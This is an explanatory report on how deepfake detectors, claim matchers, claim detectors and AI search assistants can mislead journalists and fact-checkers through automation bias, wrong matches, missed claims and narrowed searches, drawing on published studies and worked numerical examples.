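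He used DeFake in the next two scenarios, which involved videos of the government scientist Anthony Fauci and of Joe Biden's former campaign manager. The tool rated both videos as probably fake. He already thought the circumstances seemed suspicious, so we can't tell from his account whether DeFake influenced him. His next step would have been much more informative if the tool had rated the videos as probably real. This was an early trial, and the scenarios may have changed before the researchers ran the published study.

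The journalists in that study generally started with traditional methods, such as contacting established sources, according to *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists*, a summary from the University of Mississippi, one of the universities involved. They might then try the detector if they ran into a barrier, such as a lack of time. They were more thorough when a video could have a large social or political impact.

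Leaving the detector until later is sensible because a reporter who has already made some calls can compare its result with her own evidence. But she then consults it mostly when her other methods have failed. In the hospital example, nobody might answer the telephone, and a reverse image search might find nothing, with the story due in an hour. If the detector is wrong about the video, the reporter has no evidence that contradicts it and hardly any time to look for some.

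*What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025), a guide from the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that journalists in the study sometimes relied too much on the detector when its result matched their first instinct or when their other attempts to verify a video were inconclusive.

How often this happened is less clear. *Dungeons & Deepfakes* says in its abstract that journalists "sometimes" relied too heavily on the tool, and the University of Mississippi says "a few" did. Neither gives a rate to compare with the figures for Skitka's students. DeFake was the researchers' own tool, so they had a reason to play the problem down. Instead, they argued for releasing such tools more cautiously and training the people who use them, which makes their finding more believable.

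The team later ran the game with journalists in Bangladesh. Across the two countries, time pressure, the story's impact and explicit suspicions about a video affected how journalists used the tool, and the researchers saw both automation bias and confirmation bias. The problem is therefore not limited to American newsrooms. But the same team ran the Bangladesh sessions with the same method, so they are weaker confirmation than an independent study would be.

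### When the detector agrees with a hunch

It can be reasonable to become more confident when a tool agrees with you. Suppose a reporter thinks it 70% likely that the hospital video is fake, and her detector correctly classifies 80% of fake videos and 80% of genuine ones. She could see the result "fake" because the video is fake and the detector is right (0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56), or because the video is genuine and the detector is wrong (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06). She should then be about 90% sure that the video is fake (0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06)).

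That figure is too high if her hunch and the detector's result come from the same clue. If she suspected the video because a speaker's mouth looked smeared, and the detector also reacted to the smear, she is counting one piece of evidence twice. The figure is also too high if the detector does worse on compressed phone footage than it did in testing. If it is right only half the time on such footage, its result gives her no evidence either way, and she should stay at 70%. Even if 90% is justified, there is still a one in ten chance that the video is genuine, so she has a reason to keep checking before she calls it fake.

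By the same arithmetic, if the detector reports that the video is genuine, her estimate should drop from 70% to about 37% (0.14 / 0.38), leaving her unsure either way. The journalists in the role-playing study seem to have reacted somewhat like this. CJR quotes the researchers as saying that results contradicting a journalist's other checks often added to her uncertainty. Journalists sometimes reconsidered steps they had already taken or "could become suspicious of other characters in the scenario".

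Indian and Polish fact-checkers in Warren's interviews raised the possibility that a detector might strengthen people's opinions but rarely change them. The game complicates this, because a contradictory result did affect participants, although it led to doubt more than to a new conclusion. Some doubt is appropriate, but it can also do harm. If a detector wrongly flags genuine footage of the emergency ward, the reporter may begin to distrust the nurse who filmed it and discount other true things she says. The desk may then lose a good source and perhaps a true story, even if it prints nothing false.

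Separating automation bias from confirmation bias here would require many more than 24 journalists. Even if 12 of them first thought a video was fake and 12 thought it was genuine, and half of each group then saw a "fake" verdict from the tool and half a "genuine" one, each of the four combinations would contain only six people.

### Journalists and lay people receive the same wrong advice

In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) gave up the realism of a newsroom to get quantitative results. They showed eight news articles to 27 journalists, recruited through their institute's partner media outlets, and to 406 crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. The articles covered the environment, crime and gender, and came from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact.

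Participants first judged how truthful an article was on a scale from 0 to 100%. They then saw a rating that they believed came from an AI system, and judged the article again. No AI system was involved, and the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves so that six would be right and two wrong. One wrong rating presented a true article as fake, and the other presented a fake article as true.

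| Group | Accuracy before the AI rating | Accuracy after it | Change when the rating was right | Change when the rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 journalists | 88% | 89% | Rose | Fell |
| 406 crowdworkers | 73% | 82% | Rose | Fell |

The crowdworkers gained nine percentage points, while the journalists' gain of one point was not statistically significant. The 27 journalists made 216 judgements, so one point is about two judgements. They could have gained little from this system anyway, since copying all its ratings would have given them a score of only 75%.

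The AI could still have influenced the journalists substantially, even though their overall accuracy changed little. Schmitt and colleagues chart the results for right and wrong ratings without printing the percentages, but the chart shows that both groups became less accurate on the two articles with wrong ratings. Because the other six articles had right ratings, a modest improvement on those can cancel out a large decline on the two. To take invented figures, a rise of 5 points on the six and a fall of 11 on the two would produce an overall gain of one point (0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 11 = 1).

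The totals limit how often the journalists can have ended up agreeing with the wrong ratings. If all eight articles count equally, the six with correct ratings contribute at most 75 points out of 100. To reach 89, the journalists needed at least 14 of the 25 points available from the other two articles, so they must have been right in at least 56% of their judgements about those two. The same calculation for the crowdworkers gives 7 out of 25, or 28%.

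Over-reliance was therefore at most about 44% for the journalists and 72% for the crowdworkers. The real figures are probably lower, because both groups probably misjudged some of the other six articles. If the journalists got 92% of those right, their over-reliance would be about 20%. A few participants may also have misjudged the articles from the start, and would have made the same errors without the AI.

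Schmitt and colleagues also measured how far people moved towards the AI's rating. Someone who first gives an article 20%, sees an AI rating of 80% and changes her answer to 50% has moved half the distance and scores 0.5. Moving all the way scores 1, and not moving or moving away scores 0. Both journalists and crowdworkers scored significantly lower on articles the AI had rated wrongly than on the others, so even the crowdworkers did not follow the AI blindly. The journalists scored much lower on the wrongly rated articles than the crowdworkers did.

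This score is better evidence that journalists resisted bad advice than that they used good advice. A participant who changes her answer from 78% to 80% to match the AI scores a full 1, although she has barely changed her mind. So does one who started at 80% and stayed there, even if she ignored the AI. People who judge articles well will often start close to a correct rating, so they can score high when the AI is right while barely changing their answers, if at all.

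A more serious limitation is that the researchers used clearly true or clearly fake articles for the two wrong ratings, to make the AI's errors easier to notice. Real tools tend to fail on claims that people also find hard. An experienced journalist needs no research to reject a rating that calls an obvious hoax true, so the experiment probably underestimates how often journalists would accept a wrong rating on a difficult claim. There were also only two such articles, so an unusual feature of either could have changed the result.

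The reason the journalists did better is also uncertain. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that media literacy can protect people from blind trust, and say the journalists had significantly more of it. But in their table of questionnaire results, the crowdworkers averaged slightly higher, at 5.73 against 5.67 on a seven-point scale. People rated their own skills, and confident amateurs may give themselves high marks. Professional practice seems at least as plausible an explanation. Some of the journalists may also have remembered the original fact-checks, which were public.

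Participants saw one of three versions of the system, two of which added explanations to the rating. The journalists' accuracy did not depend on the version, but only seven to ten journalists saw each one, and a comparison this small could easily have missed a real difference. The paper's text and table also give different numbers of journalists for each group.

*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result, but it is evidently a new analysis of the first experiment rather than a second experiment. Both papers report 600 recruits, of whom the researchers excluded 167, and the same age groups and education levels. Several of the test statistics are identical to the last digit. The later paper gives 406 as the number of participants "including crowdworkers and journalists", which could mislead a reader adding up the samples. The two papers share one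 group of 27 journalists.

The later paper describes the journalists' results a little differently, reporting that their median accuracy was higher but their results varied more when they had written explanations. In a group of about ten, two or three people can cause both changes.

### What media detectors get wrong

These experiments matter because the tools are wrong often enough to mislead their users. Media detectors work best on clear, simple recordings. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that helps journalists verify video, gives the example of a deepfake of a former adviser to Ukraine's president. It showed him speaking straight to the camera, with clear sound and no background noise, and detectors are highly accurate in such conditions. Most manipulated material online is messier. It may have poor picture quality, several layers of editing, or speech in a language that the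 developers did not test.

Detectors learn from examples, so they have trouble with kinds of fakes that those examples did not include. CJR cites a 2023 analysis which found that most audio detectors did impressively on recordings like those in their training data, but that their performance "drops sharply" on recordings from elsewhere. The guide describes a similar pattern for video. The Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* adds that a detector may recognise AI-generated images but fail to detect a swapped face in a video. Reporters could discover such gaps in advance if developers described how they built their tools, but most online detectors come with too little information for that.

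CJR describes research showing that people who make fakes can also exploit these weaknesses, evading detectors by smoothing out unnatural textures, changing the lighting or removing visible oddities by hand. Sohrawardi told the University of Mississippi that poor lighting and heavy compression can also make detectors less accurate. The videos that fact-checkers receive have often been forwarded many times, so they are likely to be heavily compressed.

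Reporters sometimes make mistakes even when the detector works as intended. A label of "30% artificial" doesn't show which part of a photograph someone changed or whether the change matters. An editor may have used AI software only to correct the colours. A reporter who then calls the photograph fake has misunderstood the result, and a more accurate detector wouldn't prevent that.

If a detector misses a fake, a newsroom may publish it as genuine, and somebody will probably notice eventually. If it wrongly flags genuine footage, the newsroom may drop the story, and then nobody outside learns that the detector was wrong. False alarms also help people who want to deny authentic evidence. A politician recorded accepting a bribe, for example, could cite a false alarm from a respected detector. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, a 2026 survey, uses the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage such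 people gain from general doubt about what is real.

Some of these findings date from 2023 and 2024, and both detectors and the software that makes fakes have changed since. Detectors can still be wrong, because a new generator can produce fakes unlike any they were trained on. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) still describes newsroom verification as a combination of methods, such as tracing who first posted a file and comparing it with independent sources, and not as a detector score alone. It presents records of a file's origin, which can be attached to the file, as a complement to detection. A reporter can use such a record to learn where a video came from, whether or not it looks fake.

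A well-known American case shows what can happen when journalists have no reliable detector, rather than a misleading one. In January 2024, a recording spread online in which the principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, appeared to make racist and antisemitic remarks. He denied making them, and several local outlets reported that the recording was unverified. But CJR recounts that many reporters still interviewed parents and other local people, which spread the accusation further. The principal received death threats. An employee with a grudge had made the recording with voice-cloning software, and police needed two forensics experts and consultants from the FBI to establish where it came from.

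CJR concludes from the research that reporters had little hope of finding a detector that could reliably authenticate such a recording. If a detector had wrongly rated it "probably genuine", the coverage might well have been worse, because outlets that had called the recording unverified would have had a reason to drop the word. Labels also have limits. In this case, readers saw the accusation repeatedly, and the warning that it was unverified did not protect the principal.

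### How far the results apply to fact-checkers

The American role-play and the experiment by Schmitt and colleagues involved 51 journalists in total, so they are better evidence of how over-reliance happens than of how often. If "a few" of the 24 journalists in the role-play meant three (12.5%), the true rate among similar journalists could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 31%. A rate near 4% would be a problem for an editor to watch in a few individuals, while a rate near 31% would be a reason to change how the whole desk works.

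Role-play also affects how suspicious people are. Morgan admitted that it was easier to be suspicious in a game where he expected trick after trick. This matters because a detector's warnings are less likely to be correct when fakes are rare. The detector in the earlier example correctly classifies 80% of fake videos and 80% of genuine ones. If half of 1,000 videos in a game are fake, it flags 400 fakes and 100 genuine videos, so 80% of its warnings are correct. If only 50 are fake, it flags 40 fakes and 190 genuine videos, so only 17% are correct.

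A journalist who learned in the game that the detector's warnings are usually right would be badly misled at work. News desks run only suspicious videos through a detector, so the share of fakes among them will be higher than 5%, but a journalist rarely knows what that share is.

A game may also make journalists more careful than usual, because researchers are watching them and they know the exercise is about verification. But it may also make them less careful, because they have no reputation at stake and no real person to telephone. Nobody knows which effect is stronger. Schmitt and colleagues avoided some of this uncertainty by using real articles, but they asked for a rating rather than a story with evidence. Their results show how journalists changed their judgements, but very little about whether the AI's rating made them search less.

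Most of these participants were probably not full-time fact-checkers. Full-time fact-checkers should be less likely than other journalists to follow a wrong result, because they verify claims every day, have to show readers their sources, and normally have an editor review their work. They would rarely publish a verdict based on a detector's score alone.

But fact-checkers also use the same tools for months or years, while the journalists in these experiments used an unfamiliar one only briefly. People tend to be wary of a new tool. A fact-checker whose detector has been right about the last 50 videos has more reason to trust it and less reason to check the next result, even if the detector handles that kind of video badly. In Dratsch's experiment, even very experienced radiologists often made mistakes when given a wrong suggestion after a run of correct ones.

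Both experiments also gave the journalists a particular video or article to judge, so neither tested whether they would miss an item that a tool had failed to flag. Fact-checkers face that risk when they start the day with a list from a claim detector.

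## How can a claim matcher or claim detector lead a fact-checker astray?

A claim matcher can lead a fact-checker to reuse an article that does not fit the new claim, or to assume that nobody has checked the claim because the tool found no match. A claim detector is used earlier and can keep a claim from reaching her at all. Both tools score sentences and hide those that score too low, so their mistakes depend on what the score measures and where the cut-off is.

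### How a matcher finds an earlier check

Suppose a politician claims that "rents have doubled since 2020". The matcher first uses a language model to turn this sentence into a vector, a list of numbers. The model has been trained to produce similar lists for sentences with similar meanings. Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but this invented example uses three.

| Claim | Vector | Similarity to the new claim |
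|---|---|---|
| New: "Rents have doubled since 2020" | (0.9, 0.4, 0.2) | |
| Archived: "Rents have doubled since 2010" | (0.9, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.995 |
| Archived: "Tenants pay twice what they paid in 2020" | (0.7, 0.6, 0.2) | 0.960 |

The matcher then retrieves the archived claims whose vectors are nearest to the new claim's vector, usually measured by cosine similarity. To calculate this, the matcher multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the first archived claim, this gives 0.99 / (0.990 × 1.005), or about 0.995, where 1 would mean that the vectors point in the same direction. The claim about the wrong year scores higher than the correct match. Real models can make the same mistake, because the wrong claim differs from the new one by a single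 digit while the right one is worded differently.

An archive can be very large, so this first search has to be quick and fairly crude. ClaimCheck, a matcher that the Spanish fact-checking organisation Newtral developed with ABC Australia, searches about 300,000 fact-checks, according to *Semantic similarity models for automated fact-checking* (Larraz, Míguez and Sallicati, 2023). Many systems therefore add a reranker, a slower model that compares the new claim with only the best candidates and reorders them. The system in *The Role of Context in Detecting Previously Fact-Checked Claims* (2021) reranks the top 100. A good reranker may detect the difference between 2010 and 2020, but it cannot recover an article that the first search missed.

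Finally, the matcher shows the fact-checker the candidates that score above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.97 and no reranker, she would see only the article about 2010. ClaimCheck uses a second model to decide which candidates are similar enough and sends them to journalists in Slack, a workplace messaging program. *Searching News Media for Repeated Claims* (Corney, 2022) explains that Full Fact's matcher combines vectors with shared words and names to estimate the probability of a match.

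### A close match with the wrong verdict

A claim matcher may pair a new claim that rents have doubled since 2020 with an archived article about the claim that they have doubled since 2010. Suppose the average rent was 500 a month in 2010 and 800 in 2020, and is 1,000 now. The article rightly rated the earlier claim "true", but the new claim is false, because rents have risen by only 25% since 2020. If the fact-checker copies the verdict, she endorses a false claim. Her editor may not notice, because the article she links to is accurate and well sourced. A matcher can also pair claims about different places, which leads to the same error if rents doubled in one city but not in the other.

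Developers disagree on whether such a pair should count as a match. Full Fact's *Towards a common definition of claim matching* (2021) requires the two claims to have the same truth conditions, so that one cannot be true while the other is false. The pair about rents does not match by that definition. Full Fact gives the example of two sentences that report falling inflation, one attributing the statement to Boris Johnson and the other to Emmanuel Macron. The sentences are very similar in meaning, but either could be true without the other. Even identical sentences can need different verdicts, depending on when they are made. "Inflation is 2.5%" had been true in Britain in only five months of the previous ten years.

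Larraz and colleagues at Newtral used a looser definition, counting two statements as similar if they referred to the same thing, even when the figures contradicted each other. In one of their matching pairs, one sentence put the number of arrests for gender-based violence at more than 4,100 and the other at nearly 9,000. This definition helps fact-checkers find a politician who repeats a misleading argument with different numbers. But a match that is correct by this definition can return a fact-check whose verdict is wrong for the new claim. In their example, "50% of new contracts are indefinite" was true at one point after a Spanish labour reform, but the same claim without the word "new" was false. They also warn that a fact-check can "expire" when the statistics change.

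A fact-checker therefore needs to know what a tool's developers mean by "match". If she assumes Full Fact's definition while using a tool built on Newtral's, she will trust the suggested verdict too much, even if the tool does its task well. Some researchers describe claim matching in a way that encourages this mistake. According to *Automated Fact-Checking* (2021), a survey of the field, a claim related to one in the database "would not need fact-checking again".

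Negation causes a similar problem. Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *When Claims Evolve*, treat "Covid-19 is only as deadly as the seasonal flu" and "Covid-19 is not as deadly as the seasonal flu" as matching the same fact-check. The fact-check may well contain the evidence for judging both claims, but its verdict applies to only one. *Assisting the Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) handles this by recording whether the new sentence agrees or disagrees with the checked claim. Even then, the paper reports that a match with a claim rated "half true" almost never settled the verdict on the new sentence, which might repeat either the true half or the false one.

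Some wrong matches go unnoticed because the label happens to be right. If most claims in a desk's queue are false, a fact-checker who copies "false" from an unrelated article will often be correct by luck. Nobody complains, so she comes to believe that accepting matches is safe. But the evidence she publishes is about a different claim, and the same habit will lead her to label a true claim false when one arrives.

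### What 1,000 claims would look like

In an invented example, a fact-checking desk runs 1,000 claims through a matcher, and 200 of them have an earlier check. The matcher suggests one earlier check for each of 240 claims. Of these suggestions, 180 are right and 60 are wrong, all 60 for claims that nobody has checked before. The matcher suggests nothing for the other 760 claims, although 20 of them have an earlier check.

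A fact-checker who accepts all 240 suggested matches makes 60 commission errors. If she also takes the lack of a match as proof that no check exists, she makes 20 omission errors. The matcher's precision, the share of its suggestions that are right, is 180 / 240, or 75%. Its recall, the share of existing checks that it finds, is 180 / 200, or 90%.

The developers could change the balance by moving the threshold, as these invented figures show.

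| Threshold | Matches shown | Right | Wrong | Earlier checks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 380 | 194 | 186 | 6 |
| Middle | 240 | 180 | 60 | 20 |
| High | 150 | 140 | 10 | 60 |

Raising the threshold from middle to high removes 50 possible commission errors and adds 40 possible omission errors. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A wrong verdict damages the organisation and its readers. Missing an earlier check may only mean spending hours repeating the work, but if the desk has no time to do so, a falsehood that somebody has already disproved goes unanswered.

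The best setting also depends on how carefully the fact-checker reviews the suggestions. Someone who opens every match and rejects all the wrong ones would do best with the low threshold, because she would miss only six checks. But at five minutes per match, she would need almost 32 hours, compared with 12.5 at the high threshold. If she starts skimming to save time, she might accept some of the 186 wrong matches.

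Real systems show the same trade-off. When Larraz and colleagues lowered one model's threshold from 0.5 to about 0.33, its recall rose from 70% to 76%, but its precision fell from 81% to 76%. They recommend favouring precision, because wrong suggestions take time to review and reduce fact-checkers' confidence in the tool. That is sensible for a tool that people might otherwise abandon, but it reduces wrong matches, which users can see, by allowing more missed ones, which they can't. Users who rarely see a wrong match also have less reason to look closely at the next match.

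A matcher with high precision can still miss many matches. For *FACTors* (2025), a dataset of published fact-checks, researchers labelled 1,000 pairs of claims by hand and chose a similarity threshold of 0.88 because it gave 95% precision in that sample. They expected wrong and missing matches in the full dataset, which they had not checked by hand.

A matcher's precision also falls when real matches are rare, just as a media detector's warnings become less reliable when fakes are rare. The model that Newtral chose for ClaimCheck had a precision of 79% on a test set in which 45% of the pairs were similar, but only 65% on a set in which 31% were similar, although recall was almost the same. Matches can be much rarer in a newsroom. Full Fact's *Bad information ruins lives* (2021) reports that the organisation compared about 100,000 sentences a day with its recent fact-checks and found between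 zero and ten matches. If a matcher found all ten but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other sentences, it would also show about 100 wrong matches, and only about 9% of its suggestions would be right.

### When silence is reasonable evidence

In the example with the middle threshold, when the matcher returns no match, it is correct for 740 of 760 claims, or 97%. It would be unfair to call a fact-checker biased merely for relying on that result. Suppose a manual search of the archive takes ten minutes and finds any check that exists, and a new fact-check takes five hours. The search would save her an average of 20 / 760 of five hours, or about eight minutes, which is slightly less than the time it takes.

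But this average is misleading because matchers do not miss fact-checks at random. Magomere and colleagues edited claims as social media users do, then measured how much worse the matchers ranked the right fact-checks. On one collection of tweets, a matcher built on an older model lost 25 points out of 100 when the claims were in capital letters, even with a strong reranker. Several others did worse with spelling mistakes or claims rewritten in Jamaican Patois or Nigerian Pidgin. Newer, larger models were much less affected by most of these edits. A ten-minute search is therefore much more worthwhile for a misspelled post in Pidgin than for a sentence from a newspaper.

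Every model did worse on new claims. The strongest scored at least 0.97 out of 1 on the original tweets, on a measure of how high it ranked the right fact-checks. It scored 0.64 on 721 new claims, mostly from five fact-checking organisations. These claims were longer and came from a different period and platform, as may be true of the claims fact-checkers handle at work. A fact-checker who had read only the first score would trust the tool far too much when it found no match.

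Using a large language model to filter a claim matcher's results shortens the list, but can also remove relevant fact-checks. Vykopal, Hyben and colleagues (2025), in *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims*, tested eight such models in ten languages, using each to filter the 50 nearest fact-checks for each post. The models removed between 82% and 93% of the irrelevant fact-checks, but also between 15% and 44% of the relevant ones. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones may do better. But with any such filter, a user who sees only the shortened list cannot tell whether the fact-check she needed was removed.

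A claim matcher can also find nothing because the archive of fact-checks has a gap. Researchers at Duke University built Squash, a program that displayed related fact-checks during live speeches. Adair (2021), who led the project, recalled that it found only two matches in more than an hour of a news conference by President Biden. The program was working properly, but too few fact-checks had been published for it to find more. For the same reason, the team could not use it for state and local events. A lack of matches for a local politician may therefore reflect which politicians fact-checkers have covered more than whether her claims are new or true.

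### Claims that never reach the desk

A claim detector determines which sentences a fact-checker is likely to see. In *Towards Automated Factchecking*, Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues (2018) used professional fact-checkers' expertise to develop a scheme for labelling sentences. Full Fact trained a model to give each sentence one of ten labels, such as a claim about a quantity or a prediction. Other detectors score each sentence and pass on those with the highest scores.

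*Fact-checking automation with a human touch* (Adair, Stencel and colleagues, 2019) describes two lists that the Duke researchers emailed to national fact-checkers every day during the 2018 American midterm elections. One contained the 25 top-scoring statements from the previous day's CNN transcripts, and the other 25 from the Twitter accounts of selected candidates and state parties. A fixed-length list is convenient, but it is as long on a quiet day as it is after a debate. It also leaves out the 26th statement, even if that statement scored almost as high as the 25th.

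Sentences can also drop out before or after the detector scores them. The Duke poster *Pop-Up Fact-Checking* (Bass Connections, 2019) traces 395 sentences through the live system. The speech-to-text software transcribed 370 well, the detector kept 199 as candidate claims, and the matcher matched 30. Transcription errors can hide a claim completely. In one speech, Squash's software transcribed "The powerful storm that swept through Iowa" as a phrase about "armpit sweat".

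These losses add up when a detector feeds a matcher, as it does at Newtral. In the example with 1,000 claims, the matcher found earlier checks for 90% of the 200 claims that had been checked before, and missed 20. If a detector first removed a fifth of those 200, only 160 would reach the matcher. At the same 90% rate, it would find checks for 144, and the desk would miss 56.

These tools are probably more likely to miss some kinds of claim than others. Full Fact's system splits text into individual sentences, according to Hive Mind's *How we're using artificial intelligence to scale up global fact checking*. A politician might say, "The minister promised 10,000 new homes. Not one exists." The second sentence contains the accusation but is unclear without the first. Insinuations and rhetorical questions pose similar problems. If fact-checkers depend on a detector that favours sentences with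 figures, they may check politicians who misuse statistics more often than those who mislead without statistics.

Fact-checkers miss most claims without a detector too. Gonçalves, Torre and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Automation's Role in Iberian Fact-checking Agencies*, interviewed representatives of four agencies in Spain and Portugal, who agreed that automation had become crucial for monitoring social networks. Suppose 100 important claims appear in a day, and a team working by hand finds two. With a detector that catches 60, the team misses 40, but it would have found at most two of those by hand. The detector is clearly worth having, but it may miss the same kinds of claim every day, so that nobody ever checks them, whereas people reading at random would occasionally come across one.

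A desk can estimate how many claims its detector misses by reading a random sample of the sentences the detector did not flag. If the detector flags 500 of 10,000 sentences, and an editor reads 200 of the other 9,500 and finds two worth checking, the detector has missed roughly 95 claims, or 1% of the unflagged sentences. With only two finds, the estimate is very rough, but it is better than judging the detector by the sentences it flagged.

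### What the evaluations measured

No published study seems to have measured automation bias among fact-checkers who use claim matchers. Most evaluations measure the tool's errors but not how people respond to them. For example, *Squash report card* (Adair, 2020) reports that Squash displayed 14 relevant fact-checks and 20 irrelevant ones during the 2020 State of the Union address. An earlier version had matched a line about men walking on the moon to an article about road permits, apparently because both contained the word "years". The team then built a tool that let an editor choose the best match or reject them all. Adair wrote that this helped a lot, but he did not report how many wrong matches editors let through.

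Absurd matches are also the least dangerous, because any editor would reject the road permits. The article about rents since 2010 is much harder to judge, and even people with time to think disagree about such cases. When three annotators at Newtral sorted 100 pairs of claims into "similar", "related" and "dissimilar", they disagreed on half of them. They still disagreed on 30% after discussing their criteria, and the team dropped the "related" category. That made the labels more consistent but removed the one that best fits a pair like the two claims about rents.

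Newtral's journalists mark in Slack whether each suggestion is similar to the new claim. These marks are the closest thing in the published work to a log of accepted and rejected matches, but they are collected to evaluate the model. They cannot be used to detect over-reliance if they are treated as the right answers, because a wrong match that a journalist accepts then counts as a success for the tool. They also omit every fact-check that the tool failed to suggest.

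Two evaluations from 2025 involved people but did not test whether the tools misled them. For *o-MEGA* (2025), five annotators marked the words that explained why a post matched an earlier check. The researchers discarded cases without a majority, leaving 512 pairs. This removed some of the ambiguous pairs that a fact-checker would find hardest. Vykopal and colleagues asked five journalism students and one academic to try a matcher that also summarised articles and suggested a verdict. Participants rated their satisfaction with most features between 3.5 and 4 out of 5, and the explanations were among the features they liked best. A satisfied user may still accept a wrong match, and a clear explanation could make that more likely.

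*Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026) reports on a pilot of Full Fact's tools in Arabic and describes their use in 2024. More than 25 members of the Arab Fact-Checking Network used the tools, and 15 completed surveys before and after. Thirteen organisations said the tools significantly sped up their work, and 13 could monitor more outlets. Twelve could check speeches live, including seven that could not do so before. Before the pilot, only one organisation usually spent less than an hour a day on monitoring. Afterwards, eight could extract claims from interviews and speeches in under an hour.

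These are real benefits for small organisations, even allowing for self-reported answers and Full Fact's effort to raise money to restore the tools. But the results include no figures for missed claims or wrong matches. Suppose a fact-checker used to find 20 checkable claims in a speech in three hours, and now gets a list of 12 in ten minutes. She would truthfully report that the tool was faster and made live checking possible, but the survey would not record the eight missing claims.

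Missed claims mattered particularly for the five organisations that made Full Fact's software their main monitoring tool, because they had fewer other ways to find them. Local fact-checkers helped adapt the tools to several Arabic dialects, but a detector that worked less well in one dialect would miss more of what its speakers said while still saving time. After Google cut its funding in 2025, the organisations lost access and went back to monitoring by hand. Comparing the claims they checked before, during and after the pilot could show whether the tools had changed which politicians and subjects they covered.

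## Do search assistants and chatbots narrow the evidence people seek?

When no earlier fact-check covers a claim, a fact-checker has to find evidence herself, and she may now start by asking a search assistant. In small experiments with members of the public, people using a chatbot asked more one-sided questions, and people who saw an AI answer were less likely to open a source. But in a much larger trial with newspaper readers, AI answers led people to search more.

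### One closed ward, four ways to miss the reason

Suppose a post claims that a hospital "closed its emergency ward on 3 May because it had no doctors". The ward did close that night, but the cause was a burst pipe. The duty manager recorded this in a paper logbook and will read the entry to anyone who phones.

A fact-checker may repeat the claim's wording in her question. If she types "Why did the hospital have no doctors on 3 May?", she has already accepted that there were no doctors, which is what she should be checking. She will probably get articles about staff shortages. Asking "What happened at the hospital on 3 May?" would leave open whether any doctors were there.

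Retrieval may favour some sources and languages. National newspapers have published hundreds of articles about the shortage of doctors, but the closure appears online only in a regional-language bulletin on a local radio station's website. The assistant may rank that bulletin too low to use, and it cannot retrieve the logbook.

Fact-checkers may read an assistant's summary instead of the source. Suppose the assistant does find the bulletin and accurately reports that the ward closed overnight and patients went elsewhere, but leaves out the duty manager's name. If the fact-checker had read the bulletin herself, she would have seen the name and telephoned the manager.

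A confident answer may also end the search early. Suppose an assistant replies that a hospital ward closed amid a severe shortage of doctors, and lists five sources. The sources are genuine and the story is due in an hour, so the fact-checker does not call the hospital.

A search assistant can narrow the evidence fact-checkers see even when everything it says about its sources is true. In interviews, fact-checkers complain about invented sources, which they can catch by following a link, but following links won't show them that a search was too narrow.

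### How the question shapes the answer

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, such as the health effects of caffeine and future gas prices, and then wrote a search term for each. A research assistant who did not know the hypotheses rated how far each term leaned to one side. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms were one-sided. The terms tended to lean towards what the person already believed, although the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24).

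Few people seem to word their searches to confirm their beliefs on purpose. When 713 participants chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, only 8% said they had worded their search to confirm a belief, but belief and wording were still correlated (0.34).

To test whether the wording of a search matters, Leung and Urminsky randomly gave 1,658 people one of two opposite search terms, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad", to use on Google. On all six topics, people's beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the term they had used, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). The search results caused this, rather than the words themselves. When 251 other people saw identical results under different search terms, their beliefs did not differ.

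Answers from ChatGPT, using the older GPT-3.5 model, had the same effect. On gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, opposite questions left people's views about half a standard deviation apart, even though the answers mentioned the other side.

These studies measured people's beliefs, not how many sources they consulted or whether their final beliefs were correct, which nobody could know for future gas prices. The effect of people's own wording was also modest. In a study of 751 people, those who searched with their own terms kept closer to their earlier beliefs about caffeine than those who searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". But earlier beliefs strongly predicted later ones in both groups, with coefficients of 0.64 and 0.55 respectively.

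A fact-checker may be more exposed to this problem than the people who wrote their own search terms, because the wording comes from the claim. Whoever wrote the post about the ward chose the phrase "because it had no doctors", much as the researchers chose "Nuclear energy is bad". Assistants may partly correct for this. *CIVI* (2026), a framework for testing how AI systems answer civic questions, notes that ChatGPT and Claude rewrite a user's prompt into several searches. This helps if at least one search drops the assumption about doctors, for example by looking only for what happened on 3 May, but not if every search repeats it.

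An earlier experiment suggests that people ask chatbots more one-sided questions than they ask search engines. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, had 115 Americans research a controversial topic, such as universal health care. Participants used a web search, a GPT-4 chatbot, or the same chatbot with references. All three systems drew on the same 47 documents per topic: 18 supporting the proposal, 20 opposing it and nine neutral.

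The researchers took the share of each person's queries that favoured their existing opinion and subtracted the share that went against it. The result averaged 1.5% with web search, 15.0% with the chatbot and 16.2% with the chatbot that gave references, so adding references made no real difference. Participants asked only three or four questions each, so 15% amounts to roughly one extra one-sided question for every two people.

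Chatbot users' essays were no more one-sided than web search users', and their stated attitudes did not shift. But when they later read two new articles, the gap between their agreement with the article on their own side and with the other was larger than among web search users. In a second experiment, with 213 people, a chatbot that voiced the user's own opinion made the user's questions even more one-sided.

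The web search in the first experiment was also rather crude. It matched words by sound, while the chatbots searched by meaning, so participants may have kept their web queries short and neutral to suit the search engine. The chatbots used a model from 2023, and people have since had years of practice with such tools. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the interface can affect what people ask than of how large that effect is today.

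### What the assistant retrieves and reads

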